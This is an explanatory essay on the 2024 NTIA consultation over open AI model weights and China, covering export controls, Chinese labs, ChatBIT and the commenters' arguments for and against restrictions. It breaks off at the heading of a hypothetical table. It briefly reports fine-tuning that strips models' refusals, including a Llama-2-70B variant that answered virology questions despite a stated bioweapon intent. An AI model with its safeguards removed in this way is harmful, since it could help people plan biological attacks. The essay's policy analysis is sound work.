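# Open Model Weights and China in the 2024 NTIA Comments

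## What NTIA asked in February 2024

In February 2024 the US government asked the public whether it should restrict powerful AI models that anyone can download. Some commenters warned that American releases give China American capabilities, while others said restrictions would fail because China and other countries build their own models.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) is the branch of the Commerce Department that advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy. Its report to President Biden was due by late July 2024, and it found too little evidence to justify restrictions on open model weights at that time. To follow the argument over China, a reader needs to know what a company gives away when it releases a model, what the government had already done to slow Chinese AI, and how far Chinese developers had come.

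### What a release gives away

A language model turns text into numbers, passes them through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for each word or piece of a word that might come next. The model's weights are the numbers it multiplies by. During training, a computer works through an enormous body of text and gradually adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions.

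Training a model costs far more than copying it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) puts the training of Llama 2, a family of models from Meta, at 3.3 million hours on Nvidia A100 chips. At February 2024 cloud prices, this came to about $6 million, excluding salaries, data and failed experiments. Anyone could download the finished models.

With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights. OpenAI runs the models behind ChatGPT on computers it controls, and users reach them through a website or an API, an interface that lets other software send requests to a model. The provider can log each request, refuse it or close the account. Users of an open-weight model such as Llama 2 download the weights as a file and run the model on their own hardware or on rented machines.

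Kapoor and colleagues list five ways in which open-weight models differ from closed ones, and much of the dispute over China concerns three of them. One is that anyone who has the weights can change the model, usually by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning can add a skill, teach the model a language or stop it from refusing dangerous requests. Some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning as a service, and customers can misuse it to remove refusals too. But those developers decide how much customers may alter, while a foreign laboratory with a copy of the weights needs nobody's permission.

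The developer also can't see how people use a model on a private cluster, because their requests never reach the developer. Companies that specialise in hosting open models could help with some monitoring, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, but only for customers who choose to use them. A licence can forbid certain uses, but it is hard to enforce, and a determined user can ignore it.

Finally, a release is permanent. The developer and the sites that distribute the weights can stop further downloads, but they cannot recall the copies people already have, and users can pass those copies on directly. Meta tried to limit its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, but the weights spread to the public in March 2023. So any restriction that NTIA might recommend could apply only to future models, not to those already released, such as Llama 2.

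### The mandate and the questions

The consultation began with Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023. In section 4.6 (Federal Register, 2023), he gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days to consult the public and report on "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights. The Secretary was to act through the head of NTIA and consult the Secretary of State. A foundation model is one trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks. To count as dual-use under the order, it had to have at least tens of billions of parameters and perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A model that someone could easily modify to reach that level also counted.

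Section 4.6 gives only one example of a security risk, the removal of a model's safeguards. It also covers people who fine-tune models, benefits to research, and possible regulation at home and abroad. It contains nothing about rival states. President Trump rescinded the whole order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*), long after NTIA had delivered its report.

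NTIA published its request for comment in the Federal Register (2024) on 26 February, with comments due by 27 March. NTIA (2024) announced in April that it had received 332 written comments. The request does not name China. In the background section, NTIA credited the recent spread of open models to Google, Meta, Stability AI, Mistral, the Allen Institute for AI and EleutherAI, none of them Chinese. It brought up foreign governments only when discussing benefits, suggesting that open models could help citizens resist authoritarian regimes.

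Several of the numbered questions were nonetheless relevant to China. In question 1.b, NTIA asked whether anyone could estimate the time between the deployment of a closed model and that of an open model with similar performance, and what would lengthen or shorten it. If the lag is short, an ability now available only through an API will soon be downloadable everywhere, including in China. If the developers closing the gap are foreign, restricting American companies would delay this only briefly.

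In question 2.d, NTIA asked how "state or non-state actors" could use open weights to create new security risks, in defence and infrastructure among other fields, and how those risks compared with the risks of closed models. In 3.d, it asked how the spread of open-weight models could support US national security, which left room for the reply that America gains when the world builds on American models. NTIA also asked what measures could reliably keep weights from spreading (7.a), which countries the United States should work with (7.g), and whether particular people or organisations should be denied access (7.j). Question 7.j is hard to answer for a file on a public website, because a developer who wants to exclude one country has to stop publishing to all of them or find a way to check who is downloading.

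Alan Davidson, who headed NTIA, spoke at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, six days before the deadline. In *National Security and Open Weight Models*, Davidson (2024) asked how "foreign adversaries" might use open-weight models to make security risks worse, and how such models might serve American interests. He presented both questions as part of NTIA's request, although the request had not used the word "adversaries". He also said that developers can grant many degrees of access between open and closed.

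### Marginal risk

Davidson asked about the "marginal" risks of open weights, meaning the risks they add to those already posed by closed models and publicly available information. Kapoor and colleagues gave the fullest account of that idea at the time in a paper dated 27 February, the day after the request appeared. Most of its 25 authors came from universities, but some came from Meta, Hugging Face, GitHub and Mozilla, which all had a stake in open release.

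They define marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk to society from intentional misuse, beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. Their example is biological weapons. An open model can give accurate information about viruses that could cause a pandemic, but so can the internet. An analyst who leaves that out will blame the model for an existing danger.

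To apply the test, an analyst works through six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how large the risk already is without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Judge how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty.

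The group applied these steps to seven published studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. It also tried the method itself on two threats. It found that the added risk was low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers had long had tools for the job and defenders could use AI as well. The added risk was considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models had made them easy to produce and they had already harmed people.

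Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the method covers only known threats and offers no way to weigh a release's risks against its benefits. It is also harder to apply to China because it deals with misuse, and a Chinese company that builds an ordinary chatbot on Llama is not misusing the model. Washington worried that a rival state might become stronger, partly through uses that would be unremarkable elsewhere. The same subtraction still applies, however. China's gain from an American release is whatever Chinese developers can do with the weights that they could not have done without them, or could have done only later. In early 2024 that gain depended on the chips they could buy and the quality of their own models.

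### Controls on chips, none on published software

On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. It tightened the rules a year later, after learning that some chips just outside the first rule were nearly as good for training AI models as those it covered. BIS's announcement, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), described the change as closing loopholes.

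In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped a criterion based on how fast chips exchange data with one another. It replaced it with a threshold for a chip's total processing performance and a second, lower one for chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area. The second threshold was meant to stop buyers from combining many small data-centre chips into the equivalent of a banned one. BIS also required a licence for sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China, which had been buying through foreign subsidiaries.

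The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the update partly by citing the models trained on such chips. It was particularly concerned about "large dual-use AI foundation models" because they could improve the design of weapons of mass destruction and speed up military planning and logistics. Five days after BIS published this reasoning in the Federal Register, Biden signed the order that directed NTIA to ask about models of the same kind.

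Yet the export rules did not stop an American company from posting such a model online. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified software falls outside the regulations once its owner has made it available to the public without limits on sharing it further. SLAC's *Publicly Available*, a guide for staff at a US national laboratory, includes the clause that counts posting on a public website as making software available. Weights that anyone may download and share therefore qualify. BIS confirmed in the 2023 update that its limits on American support for Chinese chipmaking do not extend to published information or software. The exemption was still in effect in August 2026, according to the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*.

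A Chinese company could not lawfully buy the best chips for training a large model, but it could download a model that an American company had trained on them. It still needed hardware to run or fine-tune the model, though far less than the original training had required. People who wanted restrictions on weights could call this a gap in the chip policy. The size of the gap depended on how much Chinese developers needed the American models.

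### Chinese labs in early 2024

Five days before NTIA published its request, the New York Times reported that China trailed the United States in generative AI by at least a year and might be falling further behind. The paper attributed this to more than a dozen industry insiders and engineers, according to the Deccan Herald's reprint, *China's rush to dominate AI comes with a twist* (2024). An extract in Slashdot's *China's Rush To Dominate AI Comes With a Twist* (2024) describes a new reliance on American systems, "primarily Meta's LLaMA", and notes that Washington had limited chips and investment but not the open release of software.

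Some in China shared the worry. In March 2024, GZERO Media's *China worries about falling behind on AI* relayed a report that researchers at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had warned Premier Li Qiang of "a serious lack of self-sufficiency", with Chinese researchers dependent on open models such as LLaMA. In late 2025, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues likewise wrote in *Beyond DeepSeek* that many Chinese labs had at first built on Llama or its architecture.

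The best-known case of the time shows why the difference between these two kinds of dependence matters. In November 2023, Yi-34B reached the top of a leaderboard for open models. Its developer, 01.AI, was an eight-month-old start-up worth $1 billion, founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee. An outside developer then noticed that Yi used Llama's architecture, the plan of the layers and how they connect, with two components renamed. The company replied that it had changed the names for experiments during training and would change them back, according to TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee's AI large language model Yi used Meta's Llama architecture* (2023). The South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech unicorn 01.AI admits 'oversight' in changing name of AI model* also quoted an apology from a 01.AI employee, who wrote that the team had "dropped the ball".

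The Times's leading example was 01.AI. According to OODA Loop's extract, *China's Rush to Dominate A.I. Comes With a Twist*, the newspaper reported that some of the technology in 01.AI's system came from LLaMA. EleutherAI, a non-profit group that also releases open models, objected that the reporters had misread their source. It said 01.AI had followed common practice in machine learning by reusing a familiar design. The company's description, *Building the Next Generation of Open-Source and Bilingual LLMs*, says that it trained the Yi models from scratch on three trillion tokens, or pieces of text. If so, Yi's weights were not derived from Meta's. A ban on releasing Llama's weights would not have stopped 01.AI, since Meta had also described the architecture in a research paper. It would have stopped a company from fine-tuning Llama itself, which required downloading the weights.

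The largest Chinese companies had their own systems. Baidu, which runs China's main search engine, kept its Ernie models closed, as OpenAI did with its own. *China's Generative AI Ecosystem in 2024*, from the National Bureau of Asian Research, cites Baidu's claim that more than 26,000 businesses were using Ernie by February 2024. Baidu also credited generative AI with 656 million renminbi of its cloud revenue in the last quarter of 2023, about 8 percent of the total. Alibaba was developing its Qwen models. Three months before NTIA asked its questions, anyone, including Americans, could already download the weights of Yi-34B, which was a Chinese model despite what it had borrowed.

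## Comments warning that open weights would help China

Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, sent NTIA one of the fullest arguments that open weights would help China. NTIA had asked how open models might support US national security. In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, Withers (2024) replied that open models do not favour the United States in particular, because foreigners can run, study and build on them just as Americans can. He thought adversaries would probably gain more in some ways.

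These commenters made the adversary-access argument, which is that releasing American weights gives China capabilities it would otherwise lack or get later. Others who warned about open weights were worried about hackers or biological weapons, and they asked the government for different things.

### Withers's argument

A free model helps most in the country that is behind. If an American company releases a model somewhat weaker than the best closed ones, the leading American laboratories gain little because they already have better models. Laboratories in a country with weaker models can start building on it the same day. Withers assumed that the United States led its adversaries, as did the industry insiders the New York Times interviewed that February.

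The chip controls make the difference larger, because a laboratory that downloads finished weights can skip the training that the controls restrict. Withers wrote that open weights "effectively circumvent these controls". He added that releasing the kind of model BIS cited when tightening the controls risked defeating their purpose.

China's head start is how much sooner it gets a capability because of an American release. Withers did not estimate its length, and he noted that the effect of any one release fades as developers publish better weights.

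Besides the familiar point that users can strip out a model's safeguards, Withers argued that a state can add abilities if it has data that nobody else has. He gave the example of programming, where the best models were general models, or descendants of them, that developers had trained on selected code. He thought models still lacked sophisticated hacking abilities partly because the most useful training data is rarely public. This data includes exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) and records of how people developed them. A government with a large hacking programme may have plenty of both, and could privately fine-tune an open model on them once such models came close to being useful for advanced operations. Withers therefore wanted the US government to check regularly whether adversaries held such data. In its July report, NTIA made a similar point about attackers who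 operate often enough to collect rich training data.

As evidence that Chinese developers were already benefiting, Withers cited leading Chinese laboratories that had used the architecture and training process of Meta's Llama models to train their own models, which performed similarly. The Yi models seem to fit that description. The example is weaker evidence than it first appears, because these laboratories had not needed Llama's weights. They had also reached Llama's level despite the chip controls, which makes it harder to argue that a model like Llama was beyond them. Withers himself wrote that insights about architecture and training can matter for longer than the weights do. His argument would be stronger for a model such as GPT-4, whose design OpenAI had not published, because releasing a model's weights necessarily reveals its architecture.

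Withers also saw a possible drawback to cutting China off. If good American models are free, Chinese developers may rely on them and do less of their own research, and a ban could push them to catch up sooner. He noted that chip exports raise the same dilemma. While the American lead lasted, a "potentially attractive strategy" would be to encourage the spread of models near or slightly ahead of Chinese ones and discourage the spread of the most advanced models.

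That strategy would deliberately keep each head start small. Someone would also have to judge how good Chinese models were before each release, and the limit on open release would rise whenever they improved. Llama 2 would probably have qualified in 2024, since Withers himself wrote that Chinese laboratories had matched Meta's models. He is therefore arguing for holding back the best American models, and his argument would still allow many less capable ones to be released openly.

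### Hackers, pathogens and foreign copies

OpenAI (2024) based its warning on its recent work with Microsoft to find and disrupt several state-linked hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 to help with cyberattacks. OpenAI argued that if it had released the weights, the same groups could have run the models on their own hardware without dealing with the company.

NTIA replied in its report that these hackers had been using closed models, which suggested that adversaries might do so even when open ones are available. The reply is fair, but OpenAI's point was about what a developer can do once it finds a hacker among its users, not which models hackers choose. These groups used OpenAI's models when anyone could already download Llama 2, so a ban on open weights would not have taken away the tools they were using. Closing their accounts also did not stop them from downloading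 Llama.

In June 2025, OpenAI reported blocking more accounts connected to state-sponsored and criminal groups from Russia, China, Iran and other countries, according to the Odessa Journal's *OpenAI blocked ChatGPT accounts used by Russian, Iranian, and Chinese hackers*. This fits NTIA's suggestion that adversaries will use closed models. But it doesn't show how many prefer them, because OpenAI can't see hackers who run open models on their own machines.

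OpenAI did not ask NTIA to stop open releases. It expected the most advanced capabilities of the time to "eventually proliferate widely", partly because computing power was spreading, including in "countries of concern". It wanted developers of models costing hundreds of millions of dollars or more to test for catastrophic risks before release. For open weights, it said the tests should include fine-tuning the model as an attacker might. If a model proved dangerous, its developer could give operators of critical infrastructure early access so they could prepare. OpenAI sold access to closed models, so it had a commercial reason to stress their advantages. However, it later signed an open letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others against "premature restrictions" on open weights, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta*.

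The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, in *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), worried about pathogens that could start a pandemic. One of its fears was that AI models would make weapons programmes cheaper for "nation states or other high-capability actors". It gave two examples of how little a developer's precautions may count after release:

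- Researchers at MIT spent about $200 on computing to fine-tune Llama-2-70B. The altered model answered virology questions even when the prompt stated that the user planned to release a bioweapon.
- The creators of Evo, a model for designing DNA, RNA and proteins, had left viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes out of its training data. Less than a month after its release, somebody had fine-tuned it on the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans.

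The center acknowledged that a few small studies had found no statistically significant advantage in planning a biological attack with a language model rather than a search engine. It expected that to change as models improved, so it wanted the government to prepare narrow export controls but not impose them yet. It also asked NTIA to consider whether equally dangerous models would be available from sources that the United States and its partners could not control.

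RAND, a policy research organisation, had a similar concern about open models in general. In a passage that NTIA quotes, RAND advised anyone trying to control them to consider "which foreign actors could re-create equally capable models".

The Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) made the most restrictive recommendation of the group. It urged the government to prevent the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available, and to get better at predicting when highly capable AI might arrive. Only Withers built his case on China by name. The Center's summary names no country, OpenAI and Johns Hopkins did not name China, and the passage NTIA took from RAND refers only to foreign actors.

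### What Chinese military researchers did with Llama

The best-known example supporting the adversary-access argument came seven months after the deadline for comments. On 1 November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army (PLA) had built a military tool called ChatBIT on a Llama model (Dawn, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, 2024). The six researchers came from three institutions, two of them under the PLA's Academy of Military Science. They intended ChatBIT to gather and process intelligence and to give reliable information for operational decisions.

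They most likely used the first LLaMA, though the news coverage is unclear. Dawn's copy of the story lists the model as Llama 2 13B, but *China's Military Is Using Meta's AI. So What?* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2024) quotes Reuters as naming "an earlier Llama 13B". Cheung, who worked from the Chinese papers for *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (2024), calls the model Llama-13B and connects it with Llama 2. Yet he also writes that Meta introduced it in early 2023, before Llama 2 existed.

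The first LLaMA reached the public through a leak. If ChatBIT's developers did start from that model, a ban on fully open releases would not necessarily have stopped them, and the case would illustrate how hard it is to contain weights after sharing them with even a limited group.

ChatBIT's developers fine-tuned the model on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Cheung describes low-rank adaptation, a fine-tuning method that suits a laboratory with few chips because researchers add small matrices to a model's existing layers instead of retraining the whole model.

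Reuters reported that ChatBIT outperformed models that were roughly 90 percent as capable as GPT-4. Cheung explains that the researchers compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, another adaptation of Llama-13B, which had allegedly reached about 90 percent of GPT-4's performance. ChatBIT scored higher on BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how closely a model's wording matches a reference text. It also described the US Army Research Laboratory correctly, while Vicuna did so incorrectly. These results do not show that ChatBIT came close to GPT-4, and the researchers did not disclose whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service.

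Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called the 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most large models, and doubted that they had added much. The comparison is a little unfair. Fine-tuning usually needs far less data than the original training because the model already has its general abilities, and Withers had warned about that saving. Still, the researchers used their private data to build a better question-answering system on military subjects, which is far from the advanced cyber operations he had in mind.

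Other Chinese military research used Llama 2, which Meta did release openly. Engineers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state defence conglomerate, tested it in simulated air combat. Llama 2 chose the overall settings for jamming enemy radar, while software agents trained by trial and error adjusted the tactics from moment to moment. According to Cheung, the combination raised the jamming strategy's scores by about 25 to 31 percent. Researchers at Norinco, an arms maker under US sanctions, explored using Llama 2 to control simulated forces. These are better examples of open weights reaching the Chinese military, though they too come from research papers and simulations.

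Meta told Reuters that any use by the PLA was unauthorised and broke its acceptable use policy, which forbids military applications. A spokesperson called the role of "a single, and outdated, version" of an American model irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars to surpass the United States in AI. Fortune (2024) reported that within days Meta was promoting Llama for American national security work. Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global affairs, argued that if the United States failed to set the global standard for open models, China would.

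Meta's licence failed to keep Llama away from military researchers. It is doubtful that Llama gave them anything they could not have had otherwise. Yi-34B, a larger Chinese model, was free to download before Chinese journals published any of these papers.

### The ENFORCE Act

Members of Congress already had a bill they could use the story to support. The House Foreign Affairs Committee announced on 22 May, in *Chairman McCaul's ENFORCE Act Passes Out of Committee with Broad Bipartisan Support* (2024), that it had approved the ENFORCE Act by 43 votes to 3. The committee's *ENFORCE Act Bill Summary* (2024) said that BIS had no clear authority over AI systems themselves, so an American company could sell its most powerful system to China without applying for a licence. The Act would have let BIS require a licence for systems that posed serious risks to national security, for instance by making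 weapons of mass destruction easier to develop.

Critics and supporters disputed the bill's effect on open weights from the start. In a letter the ACLU (2024) published in May, critics described how much AI research owed to open models. They also raised a constitutional objection, that the bill would cover entire AI models even though an appeals court had held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The ENFORCE Act Secures America's AI Leadership in the Race Against China* gives the supporters' answer, that the Act would impose no controls by itself and would only confirm that BIS had the power to impose them.

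After the Reuters story, Michael McCaul, the committee's chairman and the bill's sponsor, said it was necessary to "keep American AI out of China's hands", according to Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race*. Yet in another statement from the House Foreign Affairs Committee, he promised that the bill would allow controls on closed systems without "affecting open-source models". A law with that limit could not have restricted access to Llama. In the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2024), John Moolenaar, another sponsor, accused the Chinese Communist Party of "weaponizing our open-access technology" and demanded a reassessment of how the United States protects its technology, but he did not mention the bill.

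The more careful supporters put little weight on ChatBIT. The Foundation for American Innovation wrote that Llama 13B was not very powerful and that Chinese developers had largely caught up with the GPT-4 generation anyway. It worried about Meta's commitment to keep releasing larger models, which might one day help with cyberattacks or biological weapons and would let China reach the state of the art overnight. City Journal's *Keeping American AI on the Cutting Edge*, which also defends the bill, concedes, much as Withers does, that BIS would have good reason for restraint until such systems became important to defence, because many Chinese firms depended on Llama and this gave American companies influence over global standards.

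Critics cited the same facts. The article in Just Security identified the model as Llama 1, "ancient by AI standards", and noted that some Chinese models already matched or surpassed American ones. It warned that the Act could effectively prohibit open-weight releases and leave much of the world market to Chinese developers. The two sides largely agreed that ChatBIT was not a great threat, but disagreed about future models and whether American developers would still be far enough ahead for a restriction to deny China anything. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

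### Distillation and the supply of chips

Distillation weakens the assumption behind withholding weights, which is that a closed model's abilities will stay in the country. A developer sends a closed model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. The new model gains some of the closed model's abilities, even though the developer never sees the weights.

People had noticed signs of this by late 2024. Just Security reported that Alibaba's Qwen sometimes identified itself as Claude, the closed model made by the American company Anthropic, and that OpenAI had begun to block access from China. The misidentification is weak evidence, since text written by Claude is on the web and could end up in training data by accident.

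By 2026 the White House itself had accused China of stealing from Anthropic, according to TechRadar. In the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft*, Moolenaar said that China was trying to steal AI models "because it is behind us", and called for laws to restrict distillation. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had just passed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026. These officials wanted tighter export controls, and their accusations do not establish how much of any Chinese model's ability came from an American one. But Just Security, which opposed restrictions on open models, had also written that Chinese firms could easily extract data from closed ones.

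If Chinese developers are copying closed American models, those models must still have something they want, which supports Withers's premise that the side behind has the most to gain. It also means that withholding the weights has not kept everything from them. But a provider of a closed model can look for suspicious patterns of use and close accounts. A developer copying the model can learn only from its answers, and needs its own model and the chips to train it. Downloading weights is simpler and gives the developer the whole model. Closed access can therefore slow a rival down and raise its costs, but it does not fully protect a lead.

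A closed developer must also protect its weights from theft. A January 2025 BIS rule, since withdrawn, required licences for sending some model weights abroad. In a passage of the rule quoted in Wccftech's *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*, BIS warned that thieves could copy stolen weights and send them anywhere in the world instantly. BIS considered this risk even greater than the one it already faced with chips bought through foreign subsidiaries.

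Chinese developers have had other ways to get computing power. The Foundation for American Innovation mentioned smuggling. Companies can also rent time on chips in data centres abroad. The American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* describes this gap in the controls, which a proposed law, the Remote Access Security Act, was meant to close. Each route makes it more likely that a Chinese laboratory can train a model it might otherwise have had to download.

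The US government then issued a rule that, according to Lawfare, lets companies legally sell China chips such as Nvidia's H200, up to half the number of each chip sold in the United States. Exporters have to certify that their Chinese customers screen users to keep the military out. Lawfare estimated that sales could reach nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips. That is roughly twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026, and enough to train models that match or exceed the best American ones.

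In 2024 the Foundation for American Innovation expected the chip controls to widen the American lead if the US government could close the gaps in enforcement. Withers's argument also relied on the controls. If a Chinese laboratory has enough chips to train a frontier model, an American release can still save it time and money, but no longer gives it a model it lacked the chips to train.

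## Comments arguing that restrictions would fail

Opponents of restrictions replied that China did not depend on American weights. They argued that if Chinese developers could train a comparable model themselves, or download one from another country, a ban would hurt American companies and keep little from Beijing. Castro (2024) made this argument to NTIA in *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, part of a Washington think tank.

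Castro expected open models to exist whatever the US government did, and he thought the important question was whether Americans would lead in building them. He argued that if the United States restricted its own developers, "other nations, including China, would fill that void", and American firms that wanted to build open models might move abroad. The government would then have less influence over the best open models and less oversight of their risks, and it could do little to stop releases in other countries. Castro did not estimate how good Chinese models were or how soon they might replace American ones. His main evidence was an earlier dispute over encryption.

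### The encryption precedent

In the early 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann created and published Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program for encrypting messages with keys far stronger than the export rules allowed. The government investigated him but eventually dropped the case. Castro concluded that limits on lawful distribution had not kept encryption from bad actors and had hurt American companies that could not build it into their products.

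Meta used the same precedent, citing the limits on encryption in early web browsers. Chilson and Whitehair (2024) also used it in *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration*, written for the Abundance Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technologies. They wrote that lawsuits and the spread of strong encryption abroad persuaded President Clinton to take commercial encryption software off the munitions list. They do not name China when arguing that restrictions would fail, and Castro's encryption example is about "bad actors" rather than rival states.

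The analogy holds for what happens after publication. Anyone can copy a published program or file of weights, and nobody can recall the copies. Foreigners could also get a substitute for either from someone outside American jurisdiction.

The comparison with encryption fails partly because a foreign substitute for a leading language model is much harder to make. One programmer could write PGP from published mathematics, but training a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips, and the United States already restricted China's access to those. Encryption also ages slowly, so a government that delays its spread gains only once. Models go out of date within a year or two, so a country that is always eight months behind may stay at a disadvantage for as long as the gap lasts. Finally, the encryption rules kept foreign customers from getting the product at all, whereas an American company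 barred from publishing weights could still sell them access to a closed model.

Castro's other historical example fits China even less well. Criminals such as John Dillinger used cars to escape after bank robberies, and the government responded by strengthening the police instead of banning cars. The US government cannot police a foreign army's use of language models. It can only strengthen its own defences, which takes time.

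### Whether China needs American weights

The simplest argument that restrictions would fail is that China will build equivalent models itself. This would defeat a restriction only if Chinese developers had enough chips, data and skilled people, and could make progress without relying on earlier American releases. They would also have to do it soon, because a model that arrives five years later is poor evidence that a restriction failed.

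Trivedi and Meysenburg (2024), in *Comments of New America’s Open Technology Institute*, made this case most directly. They wrote that North Korea, Iran and "certainly China" could train their own foundation models, and that such countries "don't need open U.S. models". They also argued that Beijing would not want these models, because it feared that American code might contain hidden ways to attack China and wanted more control than an open American model would allow.

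However, a government's suspicion does not stop its engineers from downloading a useful model. Researchers at Chinese military institutes built on Llama, and Chinese start-ups studied its design. Trivedi and Meysenburg also noted that hostile states were trying to weaponize ChatGPT, so those states were evidently willing to use an American model even when its owner could monitor them.

GitHub (2024), the Microsoft-owned site where developers share code, wrote that state actors could recreate powerful foundation models "from scratch today". It named China only in a footnote, citing government-supported projects there and in the United Arab Emirates that had released models with more than 100 billion parameters. Those releases show that the projects could train large models, but parameter counts don't measure quality. GitHub argued more convincingly that once a closed model shows that something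 is possible, well-funded rivals may work out how to do it without seeing the design. It also accepted that individuals and groups without a state's resources might gain from open weights, so restrictions that would fail against China might still work against terrorists.

Meta cited Chinese companies' claims about their own models. Tencent claimed that Hunyuan beat GPT-3 and Llama 2 on some tests, Baidu claimed that Ernie 4.0 was more capable than GPT-4, and Alibaba claimed that a Qwen model for images and text beat OpenAI's equivalent on some benchmarks. Meta also predicted that open models would match and then exceed closed ones, citing Llama 2, which outperformed GPT-3 on many benchmarks. But OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, three years before Llama 2. If open models always took three years to catch up, withholding the weights of the best closed models would delay China considerably.

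NTIA had asked commenters to estimate this lag. Meta replied that no general estimate was possible and instead discussed how long customers take to put a model into service.

### Whether other countries would release them anyway

The most detailed discussion of China is in the Center for Democracy & Technology's *NTIA’s Request for Comment regarding Dual-Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The group, which campaigns for civil liberties online, looked at the largest models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. Among those it counted as having more than 35 billion parameters were Qwen, Yi and DeepSeek from China, Falcon from the Emirates and Mixtral from France. Llama 2 was the only American one. (Yi-34B, the model it linked to, is slightly too small for the category.)

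China could therefore download capable models from elsewhere "regardless of US policy". This argument works even if Chinese developers are bad at training models, but it requires a foreign model about as good as the restricted American one, a developer who could make it without American weights, and a foreign government that allows its release.

One of the group's examples fails that last condition. The group listed Stable Beluga as a model from England, but Stability AI had made it by fine-tuning Meta's Llama models. Meta's list of open models advancing "around the world" included Vicuna, which was also adapted from Llama. Neither model would have existed in that form if Meta had kept its weights private. Falcon and Mixtral are better evidence because their developers trained them themselves.

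The Center for Democracy & Technology and Withers of CNAS drew different conclusions about Chinese dependence from much the same facts. The Center acknowledged reports that a Chinese start-up had used a variant of Llama 2's architecture, but it had seen no major Chinese open model that used Llama 2's weights. Withers thought the borrowed architecture and training methods were themselves a substantial benefit.

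The Center also conceded that open release gives some new advantage to anyone, including China, who wants to build AI without relying on a few closed providers. It acknowledged too that limits on American releases would slow the development of open models worldwide, because other developers would lose the American contribution. The Center regarded this slowdown as a drawback, but someone worried about China could see it as the purpose of the limits.

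### Whether Chinese models would take the market

Commenters also predicted that a restriction would leave the world market to Chinese models. This could happen even if the restriction kept a valuable American model from China for a year, because developers in Brazil or Indonesia would also lose access and might switch to Qwen.

The prediction will come true only if many users want weights they can run and modify themselves and would not accept an American API instead, Chinese companies keep releasing good models, and developers in Europe or elsewhere do not take the Americans' place. On Chinese supply, Meta noted that China's Global AI Governance Initiative made open-source release a stated aim. This is in some tension with Trivedi and Meysenburg's description of a government that needs tight control over its models, though Beijing might control a model's political output and still welcome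 its use abroad.

Meta warned that restrictions would leave a "vacuum that other countries would be eager to fill", with models that might carry censorship abroad. It compared this to what happened with 5G, the mobile network standard. Uncertainty about American rules on dealing with Huawei had discouraged American companies from helping to set the standard, and Meta said this helped Huawei dominate. The comparison probably overstates how long a lost lead would last, because a mobile operator cannot easily replace its network, while a software company can often switch to a better model in weeks. Meta also had a direct interest in avoiding restrictions, since it was the leading American company releasing large open models.

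Other comments touched on the subject without arguing that restrictions would fail. The Software & Information Industry Association's *Response to NTIA’s Request for Comment* (2024) described American open models as a source of "soft power" and contrasted them with models from "certain other countries" that might be required to contain vulnerabilities or biases. Stout's *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics* (2024) warned more generally that burdens on open-source developers could weaken American leadership.

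### What a delay is worth

Restrictions can be useful even if they only delay China in getting a capability. A delay leaves time for the early access that OpenAI had proposed for operators of critical infrastructure, and it lets the American armed forces adopt the capability before a rival has it. Commenters who argue that restrictions are futile therefore have to show that the delay would be too short to justify their drawbacks.

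How long a restriction would delay China depends on when other developers, foreign or Chinese, produce an equally good model. Suppose an American company plans to release a model's weights in month 0, a company in a third country will release an equally good model in month 8, and a Chinese laboratory will finish its own in month 12. If the US government blocks the American release, China can download the third country's model in month 8. The restriction would then delay China by at most eight months, or less if a Chinese laboratory copies some of the abilities through a closed model's API.

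Now suppose the Chinese laboratory could finish in month 12 only because it had learned from earlier American releases, and would otherwise have needed until month 18. China would still get an equal model from the third country in month 8, so the delay would change only if that release also came later or never came.

| Hypothetical case | Third country's release | China's own model | Longest delay |
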